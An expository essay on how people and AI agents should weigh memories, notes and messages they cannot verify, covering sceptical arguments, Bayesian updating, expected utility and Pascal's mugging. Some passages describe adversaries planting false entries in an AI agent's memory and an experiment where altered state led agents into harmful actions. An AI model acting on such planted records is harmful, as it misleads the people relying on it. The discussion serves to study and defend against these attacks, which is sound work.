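# How to act when memories and inputs cannot be verified

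## The problem of acting on records that cannot be checked

People and machines act on information from memory, notes, messages and instruments, usually with no independent way to confirm it at the time. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and decision theory, the study of rational choice, both address how they should act in this situation. Engineers now face the same question in practice because they build AI agents that keep written memories between sessions and act on them.

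Here, a record is anything present now that carries a claim about how things were or are, such as a memory, a diary entry, a colleague's message or a gauge reading. The agent must choose now, with only its present records to go on. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this situation for AI agents. The world is in some hidden state, and the agent forms a belief about that state using only its stored claims, which may be out of date. A person who relies on last month's diary is in the same position.

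Records often cannot be checked because checking would take too long or cost too much. An engineer with an hour to spare could walk down to the pump room and look. Other records cannot be checked at all, because the event left no other trace.

### The record and the event

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind*, observed that "everything constituting a memory-belief is happening now". The event itself is over, so nobody can hold it up beside the memory and compare the two. (Russell pressed the point as far as a world that began five minutes ago, complete with false memories, though he found that hypothesis uninteresting.)

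Russell thought that people tell a good memory from a bad one by a feature of the memory itself, a feeling of familiarity. Clarity is not a reliable guide, because a tired person may picture a friend's face vividly but horribly distorted. Familiarity misleads too, since almost everyone has at some time had the illusion that the present moment has happened before. An AI agent's memory has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues describe stored claims that carry a time of writing, a source and a confidence score. These help, but they are kept in the same store as the claim, so whatever corrupted the claim may have corrupted them as well.

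The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* points out that having seen something does not by itself explain knowing it now, because memory has to connect the two. A witness who says "I know it happened, I saw it" has therefore given only part of the explanation. Human memory can change what it retains, and on the prevailing view, remembering normally generates new content. The evidence does not show that this generally makes memories less accurate. A memory can differ from the original experience and still be right about what matters.

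### Four ways a record fails

Random errors are unconnected to one another, and nobody makes them on purpose. For example, a gauge may read slightly high one minute and slightly low the next, or a clerk may occasionally transpose two digits.

A record can also become stale, which means that it stays the same while the facts it describes change. A customer's stored address, for example, becomes wrong when the customer moves house. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), which deals with the design of AI agents, calls this threat "stale-but-confident" memory, in which the agent easily retrieves an old entry and acts confidently on an assumption that is no longer true. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) find that tests of programs that learn from reward concentrate on whether an agent retains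 information and neglect whether it can overwrite outdated information.

Records also lose information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in agents built on language models, stresses that a well-designed system does not only add entries but also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. A summary that drops "probably" changes the claim. In human memory, the missing part may be a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. Someone believes a story, has some reason to distrust it, forgets the reason, and later seems to remember that the story is true. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is justified, but the person who has to act on it cannot tell from the memory that anything is missing.

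Finally, someone may alter a record on purpose, by forging a signature, editing a log or planting a false entry in an AI agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring distinguish accidental changes to memory, such as amnesia after a car crash, from adversarial ones, in which one agent changes another's memory for its own ends.

A false record, whatever its cause, can lead to more false records. The survey of agent memory describes a loop in which an agent's memories affect its actions, and its actions determine what it records next. One bad entry can introduce errors into the store for many later steps.

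### Why deliberate errors are worse

If a gauge gives a wrong yes-or-no reading one time in ten and its errors are independent, the majority of three readings is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a saboteur who can alter all five readings can choose the majority result, and a sixth reading from the same gauge doesn't help.

Computer scientists have exact results on a version of this contrast, in which a program sees many labelled examples and has to find the rule behind the labels. In the random version, chance flips each label at a fixed rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient learning algorithms can still be adapted to reach any desired accuracy, provided the rate stays below one half by some margin. The adversarial version comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of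 Malicious Errors*. Their adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the whole history of the learner's computation, and generates errors based on that history.

No amount of data lets a learner succeed once malicious examples make up a large enough share of the total. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives this threshold as ε/(1+ε), where ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate. For a tolerated error of 5%, the threshold is about 4.8%, so an adversary who controls one example in twenty can prevent the learner from guaranteeing 95% accuracy. Randomly flipping two labels in five does not necessarily prevent it.

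These are worst-case theorems, and most forgers know far less than Kearns and Li's adversary. They also concern learning a general rule from large samples. A single note about one afternoon cannot be averaged with others, so even random errors in it remain.

Staleness and loss fall between the two cases because nobody intends them, yet their errors tend to lean the same way. For example, five copies of an old address will agree with one another even though the address is wrong. Unintended errors are not always independent, so they don't necessarily cancel out.

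### The idealised agent and the embedded one

Much of the formal theory of rational action leaves this whole difficulty out. Its best-known ideal learner is AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step AIXI chooses its action as a function of everything that it has done and observed so far:

a(t) = π(h(t)), where h(t) is the complete and correct history up to time t, and π is the policy, the rule that turns histories into actions.

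AIXI is always certain of its past observations, even when it is very uncertain what kind of environment it faces. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, a video game player who watches the screen and presses the buttons. Nothing in the game can directly alter his mind. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call such an agent a "Cartesian dualist" because it assumes it acts on the world from outside.

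The other character in *Embedded Agency* is Emmy, who plays real life. She consists of the same stuff as everything around her, and that includes her memory. Orseau and Ring work this into the formula. They replace the true history with the current contents of memory, m(t), and allow the environment to write those contents:

a(t) = π(m(t)).

With this change, two quite different pasts can leave the same m(t), and any agent that follows the formula must then treat them alike. The survey's description of a language-model agent has the same structure. The action depends on the current input, what the agent retrieves from its memory, and its goals, so the past affects the action only through the traces it has left.

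Some parts of an agent's memory can be better protected than others. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it more realistic to give the agent a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor modify, alongside a larger vulnerable one.

Several versions of AIXI treat the agent as part of the world, but such a version can still assume that the agent's memory is intact. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that explains the agent's own actions by the same laws as its observations. In their equations, the agent still conditions on its full, unaltered history, which Emmy is not guaranteed to have.

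### What a note is worth

An agent that cannot verify its history can still reason about how likely its records are to be true. The usual tool is the credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms. The first is that an agent's credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities should add up to 1. The second, conditionalization, is that when the agent learns something, it should set its credence in any possibility the evidence rules out to 0 and scale up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1.

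Suppose an engineer finds a note that reads "pump checked". Before she saw it, her credence that someone had checked the pump was 0.7. She thinks such a note would appear with probability 0.95 if someone had checked the pump and 0.05 if nobody had, perhaps because a colleague labelled the wrong machine. Later she hears of forged notes at the plant and raises the second probability from 0.05 to 0.5. The table shows her credences in both cases.

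| Possibility | Before, no forgery | After seeing the note | Before, forgery likely | After seeing the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, note present | 0.665 | 0.978 | 0.665 | 0.816 |
| Checked, no note | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Not checked, note present | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.150 | 0.184 |
| Not checked, no note | 0.285 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. Write C for "someone checked the pump" and N for "the note is here":

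P(C given N) = P(N given C) × P(C) / [P(N given C) × P(C) + P(N given not-C) × P(not-C)]

Without forgery this is 0.665/0.680, or about 0.98. With forgery it falls to 0.665/0.815, or about 0.82. Doctors use the same arithmetic to work out what a positive test means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains. They need to know how often sick patients test positive, how often healthy ones test negative, and how common the disease is.

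The engineer has learned that a note is present, not that the pump is in order, and an agent that ignores this distinction has trusted the note before weighing it. The probability of finding the note beside a checked pump is 0.95 in both cases. Only the probability of finding it beside an unchecked pump has changed. If that also rose to 0.95, her credence would stay at 0.7 and the note would be worthless as evidence, even if it happened to be true. A record's value as evidence depends on how likely it would be to exist if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general principle that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Neat handwriting and a plausible time of day do little to rule out a competent forger, who would supply both.

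A slight suspicion lowers the engineer's credence much less. The 0.5 corresponds to a chance of nearly one half that a forger would supply a note whenever nobody had checked the pump. If she puts that chance at 5%, the 0.05 rises only to about 0.10, and her credence after seeing the note is still about 0.96.

To choose an action, an agent needs to consider how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, combines the two. The agent multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose that starting a checked pump is worth 10, starting an unchecked one is worth −100, and leaving the pump off is worth 0. At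 a credence of 0.98 that the pump was checked, starting it has an expected value of about 8, so the engineer should start it. At 0.82 the expected value is about −10, so she should leave it off. The break-even credence is about 0.91. The credence an agent needs in a record depends on the possible results of acting on it. If starting an unchecked pump were worth −20, for example, a credence of 0.82 would be more than enough.

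The calculation's weakness is its inputs. The engineer's 0.7 and 0.05 rest on her memory of how the plant runs, which she also cannot check from her position. If her prior were 0.2 instead of 0.7, the same note in the case without forgery would bring her to only 0.83. Bayes' rule determines how far a record should move an agent's credence, but it does not justify the prior. Some Bayesians accept any coherent prior credences, while others require more.

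### Misplaced trust and paralysis

An agent that cannot check its records can go wrong by trusting them too readily. Wang and colleagues tested this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an AI agent carries out tasks with software tools. They let the agent store memories, in many cases changed the hidden state behind them, and froze the first consequential action the agent proposed. Always going ahead let a harmful action through in 67% of cases, while running every available check reduced this to 24%. So much harm may have remained because the test included unreliable checks and facts that no check could settle. The experimenters planted the changes on purpose, so the 67% figure does not indicate how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

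The opposite error is to let doubt prevent all action. If the engineer will not start the pump until her credence reaches 1, she will never start it, and in the case without forgery she gives up an expected gain of 7.6 each time. If she goes to look for herself, she still relies on records, namely a gauge and her memory of which valve is which. Leaving the pump off is also a choice, and in a flooding basement its value would be far below 0. Wang and colleagues include a penalty for abstaining in their formula to discourage unnecessary refusal. Without that penalty, an agent that declined every action would get a perfect score.

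## Arguments for doubting every memory and input

The engineer at the plant doubted one note because she had heard of forgeries. Philosophers have also devised arguments for doubting every record at once, even with no particular reason to suspect any of them. These arguments use sceptical scenarios, in which an agent has exactly the records it has now but most of their content is false.

### A deceiver and a five-minute-old world

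René Descartes began his *Meditations on First Philosophy* by observing that he had accepted many false opinions since his youth. He decided that once in his life he had to give up all his opinions and rebuild from the foundations. The senses sometimes mislead, he reasoned, and a dream can pass for waking life. He then imagined an all-powerful, evil deceiver behind everything he seemed to perceive. Today, as the physicist Carroll (2017) notes in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, people might worry instead that they are brains in vats or live inside a computer simulation. The argument has the same steps in each version:

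1. If a deceiver were producing all of an agent's sensory experience, that experience would be exactly as it is now.
2. So the agent cannot tell from experience that there is no deceiver.
3. To know anything through the senses, the agent must first rule out the deceiver.
4. So the agent knows nothing through the senses.

Most of the disagreement is over whether an agent must rule out a deceiver before trusting its senses. Philosophers who defend trusting the senses by default say it need not. The claim that experience cannot show whether there is a deceiver is harder to deny. Suppose an agent has a credence of one in a million that a deceiver is imitating an ordinary world perfectly. Its present experience is equally probable with or without the deceiver, so Bayes' rule leaves the credence at one in a million. More experience of the same kind will neither lower nor raise it.

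The only belief Descartes found he could not doubt was that he was thinking and therefore existed. To justify trusting his senses again, he relied on a proof of God's existence, and Carroll thinks later commentators were right to be sceptical of it. The belief also covers only his present thought, so he could not use it to establish what he was thinking a minute earlier.

Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago raises the same difficulty for memory. Since no event at one time logically guarantees an event at another, people could have exactly the memories they have now even if there had been no past. Nothing that happens now or later can disprove the hypothesis. Diaries, tree rings and witnesses don't help, because they too would be five minutes old.

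Russell is famous for this sceptical thesis (Baldwin 2001), but he did not ask anyone to take it seriously. He called it "logically tenable, but uninteresting", and used it only to analyse what happens when people remember. In the same lecture he wrote that nobody can in practice doubt that they got up that morning. He also admitted that practical usefulness is almost the only reason anyone can give for believing that memory is not a complete delusion.

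Someone who is sure that the past was real can still wonder whether they remember it correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* therefore treats scepticism about memory's accuracy separately from scepticism about the past.

### The circle in testing memory

The natural reply is that memory has a good track record. Hasan, in *The Reliability of Memory*, sets out the sceptical argument that blocks this reply:

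1. To be justified in believing something on the basis of memory, a person needs an independent reason to think that memory is reliable.
2. Any such reason is so complex that the person must rely on memory to use it.
3. Relying on memory to justify relying on memory is circular and provides no support.
4. So nobody is justified in believing anything on the basis of memory.

Suppose that on a hundred occasions a woman remembered leaving her keys in a drawer, and on 98 of them she found the keys there. To use this record, she has to remember both where she expected the keys to be and where she found them. If she kept a tally in a notebook, she still has to remember what the marks mean and that she made them at the time. The problem extends to all learning from experience, since good reasoning from past cases relies on past observation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out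 that memory makes this possible.

Agreement among memories doesn't clearly solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that coherence can strengthen the justification beliefs already have, but cannot create it. A person would also have to keep many memories in mind to notice that they agree.

Ancient sceptics knew the general form of this difficulty, which philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma. A sceptic can ask for a reason for any belief, and then for a reason for that reason. The chain of reasons must go on forever, return to something already used, or stop at an unsupported assumption. A person who supports a memory with a diary, the diary with a witness and the witness with another document has started a regress, while the woman with the keys has reasoned in a circle.

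Hasan lists several responses from philosophers. Some say that memory can justify a belief even if the believer has no reason to think memory reliable. Others say that trust in memory is an entitlement that needs no inference. Both groups rely on an assumption and argue that it needs no further support. A third group accepts that the reasoning is circular but says the circularity is harmless.

The sceptic can also seem inconsistent. Nobody can hold the whole sceptical argument in mind at once, so anyone who accepts its conclusion has relied on memory to reach it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour concludes that scepticism about memory does not really tell people to give up particular beliefs, since they would need memory to follow that advice.

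Hasan replies with an example from Richard Fumerton, in which a community settles questions by consulting an eight ball, the fortune-telling toy. A sceptic asks the ball whether it is reliable and gets the answer "No". The community can object that if the answer is right, the sceptic has no good reason to believe it, but they clearly still have a problem. An argument that undermines itself can still expose a fault in the method that produced it, and its failure does not show that the method works.

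### Testing memory within a single moment

In a 1942 article called *Memory*, the economist Roy Harrod tried to justify trust in memory without relying on memory. As Hasan presents the argument, Harrod used the "specious present", the short stretch of time that a person experiences as now. Someone who sees a flash of lightning may predict that it will end and see it end within one such stretch, so they can check the prediction without having to remember it. Only an informative memory would give them grounds to predict that the lightning will vanish and that any chairs in view will stay. Since countless other things might have happened, Harrod took the success of such predictions as strong evidence that memory is informative.

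To make predictions from a remembered past, Harrod needed a rule of induction that does not depend on memory. His rule was that a pattern is more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, and less likely to continue the further ahead one predicts.

In 1960 Robert Coburn objected that the same evidence supports hypotheses on which memory is wrong. Suppose a man hears a sound and seems to remember hearing it without a break for several minutes. Coburn's rival hypothesis is that this memory is false because the sound has been alternating with silence, ten minutes of each, for ten hours and resumed only thirty seconds ago.

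A simple formula with the same form as Harrod's rule shows the difficulty. Suppose a pattern that has lasted for time T has probability T/(T + t) of continuing for a further time t. If the memory is right and the sound has lasted five minutes, the probability of hearing it for one more second is 300/301, or about 0.997. If Coburn's false-memory hypothesis is right, the pattern has lasted 36,030 seconds and the probability is about 0.99997. Hearing the sound for another second therefore supports the false-memory hypothesis slightly more than it supports the memory.

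Hasan's repair is to count the apparent memory as part of the evidence. His argument has four steps:

1. The man seems to remember a certain experience.
2. Of all the experiences he could be having now, he is having the one he should expect if that memory is correct.
3. The best explanation of the match is that the memory is correct because the past experience caused it.
4. A real connection of this kind would also have produced a match if the memory had been different, so his apparent memories are generally likely to be correct.

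Coburn's hypothesis explains the sound but not why the man has a memory that fits it. If a false memory were equally likely to have any of a million contents, the probability that it would match the sound would be about one in a million. A sceptic can add a hidden cause that produces both the memory and the matching sound. Hasan answers that this explanation is more complicated, because it needs one connection from the hidden cause to the memory and another to the sound. The ordinary explanation needs only the connection from past experience to memory, and induction accounts for the sound.

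The main dispute is whether a single match gives reason to think that memory is generally reliable. BonJour objects that a person who generalises from several matches has to remember them. Hasan says that one match is enough, and compares it to a stranger correctly naming the number someone has picked between zero and a billion. That single success would give some reason to think that the stranger can read minds.

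Andrew Moon doubts that one match between a memory and an experience can provide much justification. If a man suddenly feels that the President is in New York and the television news confirms it, this hardly shows that he is clairvoyant. Hasan thinks the cases differ because the President being in New York is not very surprising, whereas endless possible experiences would fail to match a memory. He accepts that the support may be modest, but thinks it could be enough to begin more complex arguments that strengthen it.

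BonJour also doubts that anyone can judge which explanation is best without using memory. Hasan thinks comparing explanations is simple enough to do in a single moment, though he accepts that psychological findings about the limits of attention might prove him wrong.

Even if Hasan's argument succeeds, it covers only apparent memories of one's own experiences. It leaves open whether those experiences were accurate, so the engineer could not use it to establish that the pump is in order. It also assumes that inference to the best explanation is legitimate and that simpler explanations are more likely. A world that began a moment ago, with matching memories and surroundings, would produce the same evidence, and only its extra complexity counts against it. Someone who doubts everything has not granted that complexity matters. Hasan has made progress by replacing the assumption that memory is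 reliable with a more modest one, but in Agrippa's terms he still stops at an assumption.

### Boltzmann brains

Descartes and Russell described situations that are merely possible, but some physicists have worried about an argument that false memories are probable. The argument starts from entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside. Systems left alone almost always move towards higher entropy, but chance occasionally produces a dip. The probability of a dip of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large dips are far rarer than small ones.

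In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the visible world might be a chance dip in entropy in a universe that is otherwise in equilibrium, its state of maximum entropy. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that a dip big enough to make a galaxy is enormously less likely than one just big enough to make an observer. The extreme case is a lone brain that forms by chance with a full set of false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain.

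Carroll estimates how many Boltzmann brains to expect. A brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and assembling them by chance from the thin thermal gas of an old universe requires entropy to fall by about 10^66. Brains therefore form at a rate of about e^(−10^66), which is so small that the choice of units makes no difference. He applies this rate to two imaginary universes, each about the size of our observable universe.

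| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of ours | about e^(10^122) seconds |
| Ordinary observers | between 10^11 and 10^124 | the same |
| Boltzmann brains | effectively none | about e^(10^122) |

The leading model of cosmology arguably describes a universe that lasts long enough for observers to form through fluctuations. Carroll argues that lasting long enough is not sufficient, because the universe must also undergo real fluctuations that can produce observers.

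A Boltzmann brain's memories would carry almost no information about anything outside it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains this using mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one thing, A, reveals about another, B:

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

Here S is entropy and AB is A and B taken together. Nearly all chance-formed brains sit in surroundings that are as disordered as possible. The entropy of the whole is then almost equal to the sum of the entropies of the parts, so the mutual information is close to zero.

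Carroll thinks an observer cannot rule out being a chance fluctuation by looking again and finding an orderly world. Richard Feynman pointed out about Boltzmann's proposal that an observer formed by chance should expect chaos the next time it looks around. People keep finding order, but in a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers who remember having just looked again and found order are also fluctuations, and that memory is false too. The same reply applies to any other evidence an agent includes.

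Carroll's own objection is that such a theory is cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, meaning that nobody can believe it and also have good grounds for believing it. Suppose an agent's records of experiments lead it to accept a theory on which most observers with exactly those records are chance fluctuations. The agent should conclude that it is probably one of them. But a fluctuation's records have no connection with any real experiment, so the agent has lost its reason for accepting the theory. Russell's hypothesis doesn't have this defect, since he never claimed that evidence supports it.

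Carroll accepts that people might really be fluctuations, and that no evidence could noticeably reduce their credence in the theory. He proposes giving such theories a prior credence of zero, or very close to it, partly for the pragmatic reason that science could not proceed otherwise.

### Choosing which moment to start from

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, examine the assumptions on each side without endorsing either. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process whose rules are the same forwards and backwards in time. To calculate what probably happened, one has to fix the entropy at one or more moments, and the rules do not determine which.

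The usual argument for Boltzmann brains fixes only the present entropy, which is low. Expected entropy then rises toward both the past and the future, so the orderly past that people remember probably never happened. The same physics gives a different result under the past hypothesis, which physicists commonly use to explain why entropy increases. This hypothesis fixes a low entropy near the Big Bang instead, so expected entropy rises from then to the present, and records of the past can be trustworthy.

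Wolpert and colleagues argue that Bayesian reasoning requires using all the data one considers reliable, which would mean fixing the entropy both now and at the Big Bang. For some values, entropy would then have been higher in the very recent past than it is now, but it would still fall further back toward the Big Bang. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that everyone is a Boltzmann brain.

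They also deny that cognitive instability refutes the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. Let R mean that the scientific records are reliable and B that the hypothesis is true. The unstable argument combines a high probability of B given R with a low probability of R given B. It follows from the definition of conditional probability that

P(R) / P(B) = P(R given B) / P(B given R).

If the two conditional probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, P(R) can be at most about 0.01. Anyone who is also confident that the records are reliable holds three inconsistent claims and must give one up, though the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

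One variant of the hypothesis avoids the instability that Carroll objects to. In this variant, the universe would have fluctuated down to its lowest entropy in the year 1000, and entropy would have increased ever since. Every experiment of the past thousand years would have happened as recorded, so the evidence for physics would be sound, but apparent traces of anything earlier would be misleading.

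Wolpert and colleagues find a circle in physics that resembles the one in testing memory. A line of footprints is a record of a walker only if the beach was smooth beforehand. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* quotes the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker as saying, more generally, that an improbable state can count as a record only if still less probable states came before it. Trust in records therefore depends on the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy increases with time, but scientists know that law from records of experiments. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the only known way to establish the law is ultimately to assume either the law itself or the reliability of the records.

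### Possible error and probable error

Every attempt so far to prove that an agent's records are reliable has relied on memory, on a principle about good explanations, or on a prior credence. An agent therefore has no proof that would convince someone who assumed nothing about its records. Wolpert and colleagues think it is also very hard to justify a prior that would exclude Boltzmann brains.

It does not follow that the records are probably false. Descartes and Russell needed only the possibility of error, and a possibility can have a credence of one in a million. To show that error is likely, a sceptic needs a further premise, and Agrippa's question applies to that premise as well. The Boltzmann brain argument takes its premise from physics. As Wolpert and colleagues point out, someone who does not assume that records of past experiments are reliable has no grounds for accepting the physics,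 and so no reason to believe in Boltzmann brains. (David Hume had a different argument, in which repeated doubt about one's own reasoning wears belief away.)

These arguments apply equally to the engineer's note, her gauge and her memory of the plant, so they give her no reason to distrust one more than another. The report of forgeries, however, gave her a reason to distrust the note in particular. Whether someone who accepted total doubt could still act is a separate question.

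## Why total doubt need not stop action

If nobody can prove that any record is reliable, a consistent doubter might seem to have no grounds for doing anything. Critics of the ancient Greek sceptics raised this objection, which scholars call the apraxia charge, after the Greek word for inaction. The sceptics recommended suspending judgment, which means accepting neither a claim nor its denial. Their critics thought this would make life impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains, even eating, or leaving a room without running into a wall, seems to involve beliefs. Aristotle had already compared a person who believes nothing to a plant.

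Ancient authors told stories that Pyrrho of Elis, the founder of one of the two main sceptical schools, distrusted his senses so completely that only his friends kept him from walking off cliffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* treats such stories as unreliable, and the ancient biography that contains them also reports that he lived to be ninety.

### The ancient replies

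The Stoics, the sceptics' main opponents, based the charge on their theory of action. In this theory, a person has an impression that something should be done, then assents to it by accepting it as true. The assent produces the impulse to act, so someone who never assents can never act.

Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE, denied that action needs assent. For a sceptic who wants to leave a room, perceiving the door is enough to walk through it, without also believing that the door is really there. The Stoics objected that such a person would be no better than an animal or a plant. People also often have competing impressions, and someone who acted on all of them at once would get nowhere. Arcesilaus therefore added that the sceptic chooses by "the reasonable", and that an action is right if, once done, it has a reasonable justification. Scholars disagree about whether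 he believed this himself or was only showing the Stoics that, by their own standards, they could manage without certainty.

Carneades, who led the Academy a century later, gave a more detailed rule. He distinguished whether an impression matches its object from whether it convinces the person who has it. People can only go by the second, and Carneades apparently thought that convincing impressions are wrong rarely enough to be worth following. In minor matters, a convincing impression is enough. When more is at stake, it should also fit with the impressions around it, and when happiness depends on it, the sceptic should examine all of them closely. In his example, a man looking for a rope in a dark room sees something coiled on the floor. Since it might be a snake, he looks carefully and pokes it with a stick before picking it up. The engineer's break-even credence also rises with the stakes.

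Carneades distinguished assent from approval, in which a person finds an impression convincing without committing to its truth. His students disagreed about whether approval is a kind of belief. Cicero translated Carneades' term for "convincing" as "resembling the truth", but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to see how anyone could recognise a resemblance to the truth without being able to recognise the truth.

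Sextus Empiricus, a Pyrrhonian sceptic of the second or third century CE, held that a sceptic can act by following appearances without asserting that things are as they appear. Honey appears sweet, and the sceptic can enjoy it without claiming that it is sweet by nature. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus adds that hunger leads the sceptic to food, and that laws, customs and the skills of a trade guide the rest of ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of whether an appearance already includes some kind of judgment. If it does, the sceptic has beliefs after all. If it does not, an engineer whose note and gauge disagree has two appearances and needs something else to choose between them, perhaps the customs of the plant.

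These replies make it plausible that people can act on a preference among their options without a settled belief about how things are. They do not explain why the reasonable or convincing option is still the better bet for someone who thinks most of their records may well be false. Decision theory can explain this.

### How the sceptical scenario cancels out

Let s be an agent's credence that it is in a sceptical scenario. Let U(a) be the expected value of an act a if the agent's records are broadly right, and D(a) its expected value in the scenario. The overall expected value is

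V(a) = (1 − s) × U(a) + s × D(a).

To choose between two acts, a and b, the agent needs only the difference:

V(a) − V(b) = (1 − s) × [U(a) − U(b)] + s × [D(a) − D(b)].

If all acts do equally well in the scenario, the second bracket is zero and its term drops out. This leaves the ordinary difference multiplied by a positive number, so the ordinary ranking holds for any s below 1. In the case without forgery, starting the pump has an expected value of 7.6 and leaving it off has 0. If the engineer gives a credence of 0.5 to a scenario in which nothing she does matters, the advantage of starting falls to 3.8. At 0.99 it falls to 0.076, but starting is still better. The options tie only at s = 1, and even then she has no reason to prefer doing nothing.

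The engineer can act without assuming that her records are right. She works out what would be best if they were, and the possibility that they are wrong gives her no reason to choose differently. She does need to judge how likely each possibility is, so a follower of Sextus who suspends judgment about probabilities as well cannot use this calculation.

The scenarios of the previous section satisfy the condition to different degrees. A Boltzmann brain fits it well, because it will almost certainly be gone before its decisions can have any effect. Russell's five-minute-old world is even less of a problem. If the pump came into existence five minutes ago in the same condition a real inspection would have left it in, starting it has the usual result, so the ranking inside the scenario is the ordinary one. (An act whose value depends on the past itself, such as repaying a loan, could come out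 differently.) Descartes' deceiver is the least certain case, since an all-powerful deceiver could punish any act. The engineer might reason that a deceiver who punishes starting the pump is no more likely than one who punishes leaving it off, so the two possibilities cancel out, but this relies on an assumption about prior credences that she can't test.

The calculation also needs a value for doing nothing. If leaving the pump off in a flooding basement is worth −30, an engineer who does nothing because she cannot trust her records takes that loss whenever they are right and gains nothing when they are wrong. Her belief that doing nothing is safe also comes from those records.

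A small difference between acts inside the scenario usually matters little. Write G for how much better acting is than waiting if the records are right, and L for how much worse it is in the scenario. Waiting becomes the better choice once s exceeds

G / (G + L).

For example, the effort of starting the pump might be unpleasant even in a dream, with a disutility of 0.1. With G at 7.6, this unpleasantness would change the engineer's decision only if she were more than 98.7% confident that she was dreaming.

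### When someone fabricates the inputs

The cancellation fails when the error is connected to the choice. A forger usually wants the victim to take a particular action and designs the false inputs to prompt it. Acting on those inputs then causes a real loss. Suppose the engineer receives a message, apparently from the plant manager, asking her to open a valve at once. The values are as follows.

| | Message genuine | Message forged to provoke the act |
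|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 10 | −50 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 |

Opening the valve has an expected value of 10 − 60s, and waiting has an expected value of 4 − 4s. Here G is 6 and L is 50, so waiting is better once s exceeds 6/56, or about 0.107. If her credence in forgery is 0.05, she should open the valve, since opening it is worth 7 and waiting is worth 3.8. If it is 0.2, she should wait, since opening the valve is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.2. A doubt that would have made no difference in the previous case now changes what she should do, even though she still thinks the message is probably genuine.

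She also has to base s on what the message asks for, because forgers choose their requests. Suppose one message in fifty at the plant is a forgery, and all forged messages ask her to open the valve, but only one genuine message in twenty does. If this message asks her to open the valve, the probability that it is a forgery is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 0.29. She should therefore wait, even though she would go ahead if s were 0.02.

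Suspicion is not always a reason to wait, though. A saboteur who wants the basement to flood will send a message telling her to leave the pump off, and obeying would then be the dangerous choice. She has to consider which act would benefit a deceiver.

The possibility that everything is false interferes less with a decision than the possibility that a single message is forged. If everything is false, the agent cannot tell which act would be worse, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. But if someone with a motive forged a message, one act is predictably worse than the others. Similarly, an AI agent that suspects it is in a simulation should still act as if the systems it controls are real, provided its choice would make no difference in the simulation.

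### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

A scenario can also change the ranking if the stakes in it are large enough. Suppose the engineer has a credence of one in a billion that pressing the start button will cause a loss of a trillion, on the scale where a successful start is worth 10. The expected loss is 1,000, far more than the 7.6 she hoped to gain. She can imagine an opposite scenario in which leaving the pump off causes the same loss, but the two offset each other only if her credences in them are almost exactly equal. A difference of one in a hundred billion, which is finer than anyone can estimate, leaves an expected loss of 10 on one side, more than the 7.6.

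Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. The simplest proposal is to ignore any scenario the agent considers less likely than some threshold. But ignored risks add up. An agent that ignores every risk below one in a thousand would ignore a thousand independent dangers that each have a one in ten thousand chance of happening, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5%. The agent could also split a serious risk into many detailed versions until each was unlikely enough to ignore.

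Another proposal is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If no outcome can count for more than a million units of value, good or bad, then a possibility with a credence of one in a billion can change an action's expected value by at most 0.001. But near the limit, the agent hardly distinguishes between a disaster and one ten times as large.

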